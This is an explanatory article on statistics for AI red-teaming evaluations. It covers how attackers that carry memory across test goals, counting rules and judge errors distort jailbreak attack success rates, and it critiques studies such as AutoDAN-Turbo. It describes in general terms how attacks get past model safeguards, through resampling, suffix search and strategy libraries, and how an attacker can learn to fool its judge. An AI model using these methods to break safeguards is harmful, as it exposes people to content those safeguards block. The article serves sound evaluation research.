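# Evaluations in which the evaluator learns during the test

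## What changes when the evaluator learns

Companies that build AI models and government institutes that check them test the models partly through red teaming, in which someone plays the adversary and tries to get a model to write, reveal or do things its developer trained it to refuse. AI systems now do some of this work, and some of them record what worked on one test item and try it again on later ones. This can make them better attackers, but it also makes their scores harder to interpret, because the final score reflects both how well the model resisted and how much the attacker learned during the test.

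The *target* is the model or agent whose behaviour the test measures. The *evaluator* is the system or person that probes it, and an evaluator that tries to break safeguards is an *attacker*. A *goal* is one test item, such as a harmful request or an unsafe action the attacker tries to obtain. A *judge* (a person, a model or a simple program) decides whether an attempt succeeded. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of goals for which the judge found a successful attempt.

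Some studies divide successes by attempts instead of goals, so every study needs to state its counting rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a study can raise its ASR just by allowing more tries at each goal. In the tests behind *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacks on an AI agent succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals. With 25 tries at each goal, the figure was 80%.

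The judge matters as much. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), five models from five vendors re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if four of them agreed. The panel upheld 15.5% of apparent successes in one campaign and 93.8% in another.

### Fixed lists, short memories and long ones

The simplest evaluator works through a fixed list of tests. A second kind adapts within each goal by reading the target's refusal, rewriting its request and trying again, but it carries nothing over to the next goal.

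Moving from the first kind to the second makes a large difference. Against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Franco found that fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts, while an attacker that adapted within each goal succeeded in 8.52%. The two rates have different denominators, because Franco tried six templates but only one adaptive search on each of the 7,826 goals. But even if all 80 template successes had been on different goals, the templates would have succeeded on only about 1% of goals.

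*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a wider gap for defences against planted instructions. Some defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of adaptive attacks, because the fixed list was run on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 chosen for being vulnerable.

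The third kind of evaluator carries *memory* from one goal to the next. Memory here means anything that persists, such as notes, stored examples, a library of strategies or updated model weights. Automated attackers differ considerably in what they retain, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) observes that this determines whether feedback from one task helps with another.

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case, an attacker that targets AI agents that write and run code. The attacker starts with an empty memory and takes its test cases one at a time. When an attack succeeds, the attacker stores a record of what it did and its reflection on why the attack worked. It stores nothing when an attack fails. Before each new case, it looks up the three stored successes most similar to that case, with a preference for short ones, and uses them as examples.

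Any such attacker fits the same pair of equations. Write g(t) for the goal in position t, Y(t) for its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and M(t−1) for the memory the attacker holds when it arrives there. Then

Pr[Y(t) = 1] = p(g(t), M(t−1))

M(t) = U(M(t−1), g(t), Y(t))

The first line makes the chance of success depend on the goal and on the memory so far. The second is the update rule U, which produces the new memory from the old memory, the goal and what happened on that goal. In practice, U can also use the whole transcript. For an evaluator with a fixed list, M drops out and the chance of success depends on the goal alone. The same holds for an attacker that adapts within a goal and then forgets. Such an attacker may be far more dangerous than the fixed list, but the statistics stay simple because nothing carries over from one goal to the next.

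The experimenter can control the attacker's memory. In a *reset run*, the experimenter empties it before every goal. In a *carry-over run*, the memory persists and grows. In a *frozen run*, the attacker uses a fixed copy of its memory and learns nothing new, so M is the same at every position.

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores its attacker after it has stopped learning. The attacker first practises on one set of goals and summarises what it learned in a short written guide. A revision of the guide is kept only if it beats the previous version on a second set. The finished guide is then tested once on a third set, with no further edits.

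The starting memory M(0) also needs watching, because it may not be empty. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an attacker whose long-term memory lasts across runs, so its second evaluation begins with lessons from the first.

### Twenty goals, one target, several scores

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. An attacker attempts ten easy goals and ten hard ones against a target that never changes. It remembers only whether it has already succeeded at any goal in the run. Before its first success, it achieves an easy goal with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.05. Afterwards, those probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.4.

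With resets, the attacker always plays at the lower win rates, so on average it gets 5 easy wins and 0.5 hard ones. That is 5.5 wins out of 20, or 27.5%.

If memory carries over and the easy goals come first, the attacker reaches position t without a success with probability 0.5^(t−1), so its chance of winning there is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5^(t−1). Over the ten easy goals, this adds up to 8.2 expected wins. The chance that it still has no success by then is about one in a thousand, so its chance of winning each hard goal is about 0.4, which adds 4 expected wins. The total is 12.2 out of 20, or 61%.

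If the hard goals come first, the attacker spends much of the run without a success to learn from. The chance that it has no success after ten hard goals is 0.95^10, or about 60%. On average, it succeeds on 1.2 hard goals and then 8.5 easy ones, for an overall success rate of 49%.

| Run | Easy goals won | Hard goals won | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 5.0 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 | 27.5% |
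| Carry-over, hard goals first | 8.5 of 10 | 1.2 of 10 | 49% |
| Carry-over, hard goals first, both blocks doubled | 17.7 of 20 | 3.5 of 20 | 53% |
| Carry-over, random order | 8.3 of 10 | 3.4 of 10 | 58% |
| Carry-over, easy goals first | 8.2 of 10 | 4.0 of 10 | 61% |
| Frozen, with a success already in memory | 9.0 of 10 | 4.0 of 10 | 65% |

The doubled run has the same mix of goals, order of blocks and target as the shorter run, but its ASR is more than four points higher because the attacker spends a smaller share of the run not yet having learned. With a hundred goals in each block, the ASR would be 61.5%, and it approaches the frozen run's 65% as the run gets longer. A carry-over ASR is in effect a weighted average of the attacker's ASR before and after learning, with weights that depend on the order and length of the run.

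This is the problem of *comparability*. Suppose one laboratory tests a model with the hard goals first and another tests an identical model with the easy goals first. They will report 49% and 61%, and a reader will conclude that the first model is safer. Both laboratories calculated correctly, but their numbers have different estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate).

The example deliberately exaggerates by having a single success transform the attacker. Measured effects of order can be much smaller. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), where the system under test has the memory, changing the task order changed accuracy by 4.4 percentage points in one memory setting and by at most 1.6 points without memory.

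### Why shuffling is not enough

The usual statistics of testing rely on outcomes being *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. For example, a success followed by a failure is as likely as a failure followed by a success. Independent outcomes with the same success rate are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones, such as the colours of balls drawn from an urn without replacement. When outcomes are exchangeable, their order carries no information, so an analyst can simply count successes.

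With carry-over, order matters even for two equally hard goals from the example. With resets, a success followed by a failure has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and so does a failure followed by a success. With carry-over, a failure followed by a success still has probability 0.0475, but a success followed by a failure has probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, because after a success the second attempt fails only 60% of the time.

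Shuffling the goals is worthwhile because it gives every goal the same chance of coming early or late, so no goal looks easy merely because it always came last. But the attacker is still more likely to win goals that come later. In a shuffled carry-over run of the example, it wins the first goal with probability 27.5% and the last with probability of about 65%. The outcomes also remain linked, because early luck still improves the attacker's chances on every later goal.

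That link makes the usual error bar unreliable, because the standard formula assumes that the questions are independent draws. For yes-or-no outcomes, the formula gives a standard error of √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / n), where n is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets it out for language-model tests.

When the attacker meets the ten hard goals first, with carry-over, it achieves none of them in about six runs out of ten and about three on average in the other four. The mean ASR on these goals is 12%. The formula gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, but the true spread between runs is almost 18 points.

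Over all twenty goals in the carry-over run, the formula gives 11 points, close to the true 12, but only because two errors largely cancel. The formula also errs in the opposite direction because it treats the goals as random draws, when the set is a fixed half-and-half mix. In the reset run this is the only error, and the formula gives 10 points where the true spread is under 9. The two errors can't be relied on to cancel in other evaluations. Twenty goals is also very few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this type of error bar for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, whether or not the evaluator learns.

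This kind of dependence also arises when several questions refer to the same reading passage. Miller treats those questions as a cluster and corrects the standard error for the correlation within it. On one reading benchmark, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. If the answers within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as a single observation.

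A carry-over run is one big cluster, but the same correction fails badly when there is only one run, because a single run can't show how much runs differ. The correction uses each outcome's deviation from the average, and within a single run those deviations sum to zero. Applying the formula to twenty goals as one cluster shrinks the error bar by a factor of √20, when it should grow.

Biologists make the equivalent mistake when they assign treatments to cages but count each animal as an independent observation. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, gives the example of eight mice in two cages, where every mouse in one cage receives drug A and every mouse in the other receives drug B. The sample size is two, and analysing the data as eight independent mice is pseudo-replication. For a learning attacker, the run corresponds to the cage, so twenty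 goals in one carry-over run amount to one observation of that attacker.

The whole run therefore becomes the unit of replication. To estimate the uncertainty in the ASR, the experimenter has to reset the attacker to the same M(0), repeat the entire sequence, preferably in a fresh random order, and measure how much the result varies. Researchers who test systems that learn during use already apply similar methods. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) averages each memory-keeping system over five runs, most of them with the order reshuffled, but scores the memoryless baseline only once, since order cannot affect it. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) computes its error bars by resampling whole sequences of tasks. Repeating the run is resource-intensive, since five runs require five times the resources of one and yield only five observations.

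Learning also reduces *reproducibility*. A second laboratory could use the same target, goals and order and still get a quite different score, because the attacker might first succeed at position 3 in one run and position 11 in the other. The second laboratory may also be unable to start with the same memory. Guo and colleagues restrict access to their attacker's accumulated memory because a file of working attacks is dangerous to publish. Where memory lasts across runs, as in *ASPIRE*, even the original laboratory needs a saved copy of M(0) to repeat its own test.

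### Why evaluators have memory anyway

Resetting the attacker before every goal would remove nearly all of these difficulties, but real attackers do not reset. They fit their methods to the particular target and, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, "continuously seek out new attacks". In the twenty-goal example, a developer who relied on the reset run would expect an attacker to win 27.5% of the time, but an attacker who had already found one way in would win 65% of the time.

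CAISI's earlier tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a score can change once attackers study their target. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. In the terms used above, CAISI compared a fixed list with something close to a frozen run by experienced attackers.

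Memory doesn't account for all of those 70 points, since the new attacks came from skilled people working on a fresh target, and the same team might also have beaten the old list without remembering its earlier attempts. Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of memory better by running the same attacker through the same shuffled cases against one code-writing agent, once with memory and once without. The attack success rate (ASR) was 70.25% with memory and 61.23% without. This nine-point difference is smaller, but still large enough to change how two models rank.

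Memory can also mislead an attacker. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker that looks up similar past cases may reuse tricks that had little to do with the earlier success, so they keep a lesson only after it has improved results on separate goals. A reset run therefore does not always understate the risk, and it may be the right test when an intruder gets a single try and has never seen the system before.

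An attacker can reuse what it learns on one model against another. In post-competition tests, CAISI and its partners found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. If an evaluator keeps its memory while testing a series of models, the order of the models therefore also matters, and a less robust model will tend to look even weaker if it is tested after a more robust one.

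## When two attack success rates can be compared

Many published attack success rates would be hard to compare even if no attacker learned anything. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which nobody would accept however many patients took part. They find the same kind of mismatch in well-cited studies of *jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

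### What a success rate estimates

Suppose one attack succeeds on 65% of goals and another on 40%. The first attack certainly did better in the test, but calling it the better attack is also a claim about goals and attempts outside the test. For that claim, the two percentages serve as estimates of two unknown probabilities, the estimands.

Chouldechova and colleagues define an estimand by writing down a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

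- The success criterion, s, takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response really is the undesirable behaviour. It is an ideal, such as the ruling an expert would give after reading the developer's policy.
- The goal distribution, 𝒟, is the population of harmful requests that the result is supposed to cover.
- The conditions, 𝒞, are the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as how many tries it gets and whether it can practise on the target itself.

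A real test uses a judge in place of the ideal criterion s and a finite list of requests in place of the full population 𝒟.

Two rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the estimands are worth comparing, as three-year survival rates on two different drugs are. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate accurately estimates its own estimand. If either requirement fails, a larger sample only narrows the error bar around the wrong quantity.

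This position is softer than that of the group's earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), which concluded that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that the diagnosis is only qualitative and doesn't measure how much weaker the evidence from a flawed comparison is. The objection is fair in that the framework doesn't specify how much to discount a published rate, but in particular cases the size of the problem is easy to calculate.

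### One response against 392

The main case is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches automatically for text to add to each request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for its method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective.

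The two success rates use different counting rules. For GCG, the researchers ran the search for 500 steps on each request, then generated one response and judged it. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. So 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while 0.89 estimates, in effect, how often at least one response in 392 does.

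If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would therefore score 98% under the rule used for Generation Exploitation and 1% under the rule used for GCG. So the success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 versions from its 500 steps succeeded.

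They also reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses for every goal at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily as the settings became more random. This can happen because the formula applies to each goal separately, and the same average success rate can come from different probabilities for individual goals. If two goals have success probabilities of 0.4 and 0, a single response succeeds 20% of the time on average, and 49 responses per goal will almost always produce a success on only the first goal. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the average is still 20%, but 49 responses per goal will almost always produce a success on both.

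This makes it unclear how much a sophisticated attack adds to simply repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks and gave them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

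The 83% is probably too high as a measure of harm. Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful. The same researchers found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of ten requests in the political category. The judge's accuracy is also in doubt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same model 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each, and scored the results in several ways. The ASR was 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 80% with the classifier behind the 83% result, 50% with a language model given detailed scoring instructions, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers.

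The point about persistence still holds after the correction. When Nguyen and colleagues put each request to this model only once, all three automated judges gave an attack success rate of 0%. An increase from 0% to about 42% with no change in the wording of the request is a large effect.

Giving both attacks the same number of tries makes the comparison coherent, but which one does better can still depend on that number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared a tree-search attack with one that resamples random variations of the request. With five calls to the target per goal, the tree search led by 60.5% to 43.5%, but with 100 calls, the resampling attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Curves of success rate against number of attempts, which some developers now publish, are therefore more informative than any single point.

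Counting rules can also lower a score. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule that filters out requests on which an attack succeeded only by chance. If a study required ten successes in ten repeats, an attack that works nine times in ten would pass only 35% of the time.

### How the judge moves the score

Even with identical counting rules, the judge can create a difference between targets that doesn't exist. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For single responses, the expected score is

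reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one target, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so it reports a rate of 0.46. On the other, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports 0.60. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the targets are equally vulnerable, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

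Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both targets then come out at 0.5. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, applies this correction to its own judge but treats the result as a secondary check. That caution is sensible because the error rates are themselves estimates, and when TPR and FPR are close together, the small denominator magnifies any mistake in them. The error rates also have to be measured on responses like the ones in the test, since a judge validated on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

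Something close to the hypothetical example has happened with real models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. A human reader found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, no real difference. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%.

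The classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which checks the response without the request, flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human reader did not count as successes. A keyword check identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The gap between the two models was statistically significant only under the moderation tool, after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels came from one person, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a study that used only one of these judges could have found either model safer, depending on the judge.

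Judge errors inflate ASR more when attempts are repeated. Nguyen and colleagues point out that false positives accumulate by the same formula as successes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, then a target that never complied will have an apparent ASR of 39.5% with 50 tries per goal and 98% with 392.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has evidence that this affects real rankings. The study collected 6,642 human labels on responses to several attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR relied on heavy resampling, and it fell to last place after the study corrected for false positives. The study also found that automated judges did little better than chance, but it labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This made the test harder, because it excluded the plain refusals that judges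 easily get right.

### Memory as one of the conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks scored on the requests used to develop them from attacks scored on new ones. Their definitions have no term for what an attacker learns on one goal and uses on the next, but the framework extends to this case fairly easily. The conditions 𝒞 already include the attacker's information, so an evaluator can treat the state of the attacker's memory as part of 𝒞 and report it along with the number of tries.

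A reset run and a frozen run each hold that condition fixed, while the ASR of a carry-over run averages over many conditions. If p(g, m) is again the chance that the attacker achieves goal g with memory m, there are three estimands to distinguish.

**Cold-start success** is the average of p(g, ∅) over the goal distribution, where ∅ is an empty memory. A reset run estimates this average, which measures how well the target resists an attacker that has never encountered it before or can't keep notes.

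**Frozen-memory success** is the average of p(g, m*) over the goal distribution, where m* is one particular saved memory. It describes how well the target resists an attacker with that experience. *SIR* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, measures a quantity of this kind. It lets an attacker build a library of strategies on one set of cases, freezes the library, and then scores the attacker on new cases, once with the library and once with only the basic principles it started from. The difference between the two scores estimates the library's effect on the success rate. Cold-start success is the special case in which m* is empty. It has its own name because a second laboratory can reproduce an empty memory without obtaining anyone's file of working attacks.

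**Stream success** is the expected share of goals achieved over a whole run,

(1/n) × Σ E[p(g(t), M(t−1))], summed over positions t = 1 to n

where the expectation E covers the luck of the run and, if the experimenter shuffles the goals, the order. A carry-over run estimates it. It answers the question of how much an attacker would achieve in a campaign of this length, with these goals in this order, from this starting memory.

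*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) shows how a stream average mixes different states of knowledge, although the learner there is the system under test, not the evaluator. An agent worked through 134 simulated household tasks while learning how best to manage its memory. It completed 33.3% of the first 30 tasks and 73.1% of the rest, for an overall rate of 64.2%. A second version with better initial settings scored 67.9% overall, or five more completed tasks. Four of those five came in the first 30 tasks, and on the remaining 104 the two versions were less than a point apart. The overall gap therefore overstates the difference in how good the agent becomes, and understates the difference for someone who plans to use it for only 30 tasks.

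### Why the three can't be mixed

Two invented targets show the problem with comparing different kinds of attack success rate. All goals are equally hard, and as in the twenty-goal example, the attacker remembers only whether it has succeeded yet. Target X has scattered weaknesses, and finding one helps little with the others, so the attacker's chance of success is 30% before its first success and 35% after. Target Y usually refuses, but its weakness is general, so the attacker's chance rises from 15% to 70% after its first success.

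| Estimand | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start success | 30% | 15% |
| Stream success, 5 goals | 32% | 29% |
| Stream success, 20 goals | 34% | 52% |
| Frozen-memory success, after one success | 35% | 70% |

Suppose Y's developer publishes a cold-start rate of 15% and X's developer publishes a frozen-memory rate of 35%. Y is twice as vulnerable as X to an attacker with the same experience, but the published rates make it look less than half as vulnerable. No adjustment can make the two rates comparable, because the 15% doesn't measure how fast the attacker learns.

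Matching the kind of estimand is necessary but not always enough. The two stream rows rank the targets in opposite orders, so comparing stream rates also requires the same goals in the same sequence, and the same stream length, starting memory and number of tries. Even then, the attacker's memory develops differently on each target. The attacker learns sooner from a target that yields sooner, so a small difference in initial resistance can grow into a large one by the end. The resulting rates are a fair measure of what a campaign would achieve, but a poor measure of how the two targets compare against equally experienced attackers.

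A frozen-memory rate can depend on where the attacker practised. If an attacker practised on X and then used the same saved memory against both X and Y, Y may look safer only because the memory doesn't fit it. Alternatively, the attacker can practise on each target separately, with the same budget, and freeze a memory for each. Using one memory for both shows how each target resists an attacker with that particular past, while separate practice shows how each resists an attacker that has prepared for it. Both are reasonable to measure, so reports of a frozen-memory rate need to say where the memory was built.

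Memory also makes the judge harder to trust, because a judge's error rates can change with the behaviour it is judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) separates two ways this can happen when developers update an agent. The new version may succeed at tasks where success is harder to recognise, or the judge may misread the new version's work even on the same task with the same outcome. A learning attacker could produce both effects within a single run, as it reaches harder goals and changes its methods. Suppose the true success rate stays at 20% and the judge always recognises 90% of successes, but its false positive rate drifts from 5% to 15%. The reported ASR would rise from 22% to 30%, as it would if the attacker were learning.

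The attacker may even cause the drift. If it stores whatever the judge marks as a success, it also stores the judge's mistakes and later reuses whatever produced them. It can then become better at fooling the judge without becoming better at breaking the target. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using different judges, where possible, to guide an attack and to produce the final score. This advice matters more when one early false positive can affect the attempts at every later goal.

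### Red teaming without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their requirements to all red teaming. Much of it only looks for examples of failure. One genuine example proves that a failure is possible, and it may reveal a kind that nobody had thought to test for. The developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it occurs, so there is no rate to compare.

An attacker with a long memory is a better tool for finding weaknesses. It doesn't matter whether it found the weakness on the third goal or the ninetieth, or what it had learned elsewhere, provided someone confirms that the failure is real. The test conditions matter again when the search finds nothing and the developer offers this as evidence of safety. An attacker that starts with no experience and gives up after ten tries may find nothing in a target that an experienced one would break on most goals, so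 a report of no successes needs to state its conditions as fully as a report of any other success rate.

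## AutoDAN-Turbo: an attacker that practised on the benchmark before it was scored

A frozen-memory score depends on what the attacker practised on, which can include the same goals it is later scored on. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential attacker that practised this way. The attacker starts with no strategies, finds its own by trial and error, and keeps them in a lasting library. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it attacked, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, so its scores don't show how safe current models are. The test's design is still worth studying because later attackers with memory raise the same questions.

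### How the library grows

An attacker model writes an attempt at a goal, the target replies, and a scorer model grades the reply. When one attempt scores higher than another, a summariser model compares the two and describes what changed. The library stores that description as a strategy, together with the attempt that used it, under the reply the target gave before the improvement. When the target later gives a similar reply, perhaps to a quite different request, the attacker looks up the strategies stored there and favours those that raised the score most.

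AutoDAN-Turbo learns from any rise in the score, so it can learn even from goals it never achieves. The attacker that Guo and colleagues built stores only its successes, so it has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds.

The scorer only guides the attack. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark determines which attempts count in the final ASR. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of separation.

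### Five rounds of practice, then the test

The attacker first warms up on 50 requests from another dataset. It then makes five passes through HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, adding to its library as it goes. Liu and colleagues then freeze the library and score the attacker on a sixth pass through the same 400 requests. Each of the six passes allows up to 150 attempts per request.

With Llama 3 70B as the attacker model, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average attack success rate of 57.7% over eight targets. The best of the five other attacks, Rainbow Teaming, averaged 33.1%.

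The 57.7% was measured with the attacker's memory frozen, but the attacker had built that memory on the test goals. The library stores whole attempts, so it may already contain one that worked on the exact goal being tested. The lookup could well find it, because a refusal often mentions the refused request, and the most similar stored reply may therefore come from the same goal.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Someone who wants answers to these 400 requests and has time to prepare would practise on them too, so 57.7% is a fair estimate of that person's success rate. It's a less reliable estimate of how often the attack would work on harmful requests in general, for the same reason that statisticians avoid judging a model on the data they fitted it to.

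### What equal iterations equalise

Liu and colleagues recognised part of the problem. Because their attacker had a learning stage, they ran the other attacks for the same total number of iterations. This avoids the mismatch in the Generation Exploitation comparison, where one method had one attempt per goal and the other had 392.

It doesn't make each attempt equally useful. AutoDAN-Turbo can use the result of an attempt at goal 12 to help with the other 399 goals as well, whereas an attacker without memory can use it only for goal 12.

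An appendix gives scores for different numbers of queries to the target during learning. The table below averages these scores over seven targets, with Gemma 7B as AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker model. PAIR and TAP also use a language model to rewrite requests, but they don't build a strategy library.

| Queries to the target | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (10 per goal) | 12.2% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
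| 10,000 (25 per goal) | 36.1% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| 30,000 (75 per goal) | 45.3% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| 50,000 (125 per goal) | 52.5% | 22.6% | 21.4% |

AutoDAN-Turbo leads TAP by about three points with ten queries per goal and by 30 points with 125. Most of its advantage therefore appears only after a lot of practice, as one would expect if it came from the library.

It's unclear, though, whether the flat scores for TAP and PAIR come from runs with 50,000 queries. For the three Llama 2 models and Gemini Pro, both attacks' final scores are identical, to the decimal, to those in a separate table that compares AutoDAN-Turbo with the attacks in HarmBench. None of these scores matches the main results, where TAP scores 57.4% against Gemini Pro instead of 38.8%.

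The settings may also have made the attacks without memory less effective. Liu and colleagues ran every model at its least random setting, where a target tends to give the same answer to a repeated request, so repeating it gains little. Chouldechova and colleagues, by contrast, tested repeated requests at a high randomness setting.

Giving each method the same number of iterations also doesn't settle how to count the queries used for practice. In the final test, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful attack and PAIR needed 52.6, but these figures exclude AutoDAN-Turbo's learning stage. If learning took 50,000 queries and each later success saved 46, the attacker would need about 1,100 successes to make up for the queries spent on learning. Learning would therefore reduce the total number of queries in a long enough campaign, but not for an attacker with only 20 goals.

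### New requests and new targets

Liu and colleagues also tested the libraries on non-HarmBench requests from four other studies. The ASR fell by less than 4%. The drop would probably have been much larger if the libraries had mainly stored answers to the 400 practice goals, unless the new requests happened to be easier.

Another experiment changed the target. Llama 2 7B Chat built a library of 21 strategies by attacking a copy of itself. Liu and colleagues gave this library to seven attacker models and tested each against seven targets, first with the library frozen and then with updates allowed. When Llama 3 8B attacked itself, the ASR was 52.8% with the frozen library and 55.8% after updating. Across all 49 pairings, the average ASR rose from 45.1% to 47.0%.

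Some of these pairings also give a rough measure of noise. With Llama 2 7B Chat as the attacker, updating added no strategies, so the second score was in effect a repeat of the first. The two scores differed by at most 0.3 points on each of the seven targets, so the scoring pass seems repeatable, at least at these settings. But these repeats don't measure how much the score would change if the attacker built a new library from scratch, which is the variation that matters when the whole run is the unit of replication.

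Attacks using the borrowed library succeeded nearly as often as those in the main results. When Llama 3 70B attacked the seven targets common to both experiments, the average ASR was 49.7% with the borrowed library frozen, 51.6% after the library was updated and 53.3% in the main results.

This may mean that the strategies are general enough to work almost anywhere, in which case practice on a particular target matters little. Or it may mean that the library matters little and most of the success comes from a capable attacker model with 150 tries. The choice of attacker model does make a large difference. Against Llama 3 8B, the same frozen library gave an ASR of 39.2% with Llama 2 7B Chat as the attacker and 57.0% with Llama 3 70B.

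Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker seven strategies designed by people, either at the start, when its library was empty, or after it had stopped finding new strategies of its own. Adding them late helped more in all four pairings of attacker and target. With Llama 3 70B attacking GPT-4 Turbo, the ASR rose from 88.5% to 90.2% when the strategies came early and to 93.4% when they came late.

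### The missing cold start

The missing comparison is a reset run with the same attacker model, the same 150 attempts per goal and an empty library. It would show what the library adds. Running it on both HarmBench and the new requests would also show whether practising on the test goals inflated the score.

An example with invented numbers shows why both are necessary. Suppose the attacker scores 57% on the practised goals and 54% on new ones with its frozen library, and consider two possible results with an empty library.

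| | Practised goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen library | 57% | 54% |
| Empty library, case A | 30% | 27% |
| Empty library, case B | 30% | 45% |

In case A, the library adds 27 points on both sets, so practising on the test goals gave no special advantage. In case B, the new goals are easier, and the library adds 27 points on the practised goals but only 9 on the new ones. The frozen library's score drops by three points in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from a small drop.

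PAIR, which averaged 22.8% in the main results, is only a rough substitute for a cold start because it differs from AutoDAN-Turbo in other ways besides lacking a strategy library. The proper test, running AutoDAN-Turbo itself from a cold start, would have been fairly easy, since the warm-up stage already runs the attacker without strategies and one pass through HarmBench takes at most 60,000 attempts per target.

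The checks that Liu and colleagues did run make it unlikely that the 57.7% result comes mostly from memorised answers. But they leave the value of the library, the paper's main idea, uncertain.

### AutoRedTeamer: an empty memory with a full toolbox

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of the missing comparison for a later design. For each goal, its attacker chooses which attack methods to combine from a toolbox. The attacker's memory holds past goals and the methods chosen for them, the running success rate and cost of each method and combination, and notes on the current goal.

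Against GPT-4o, the attacker succeeded on 69% of HarmBench goals with memory and 43% without it. This 26-point difference is much larger than the nine points Guo and colleagues found for their attacker, though the targets, goals and kinds of memory differ.

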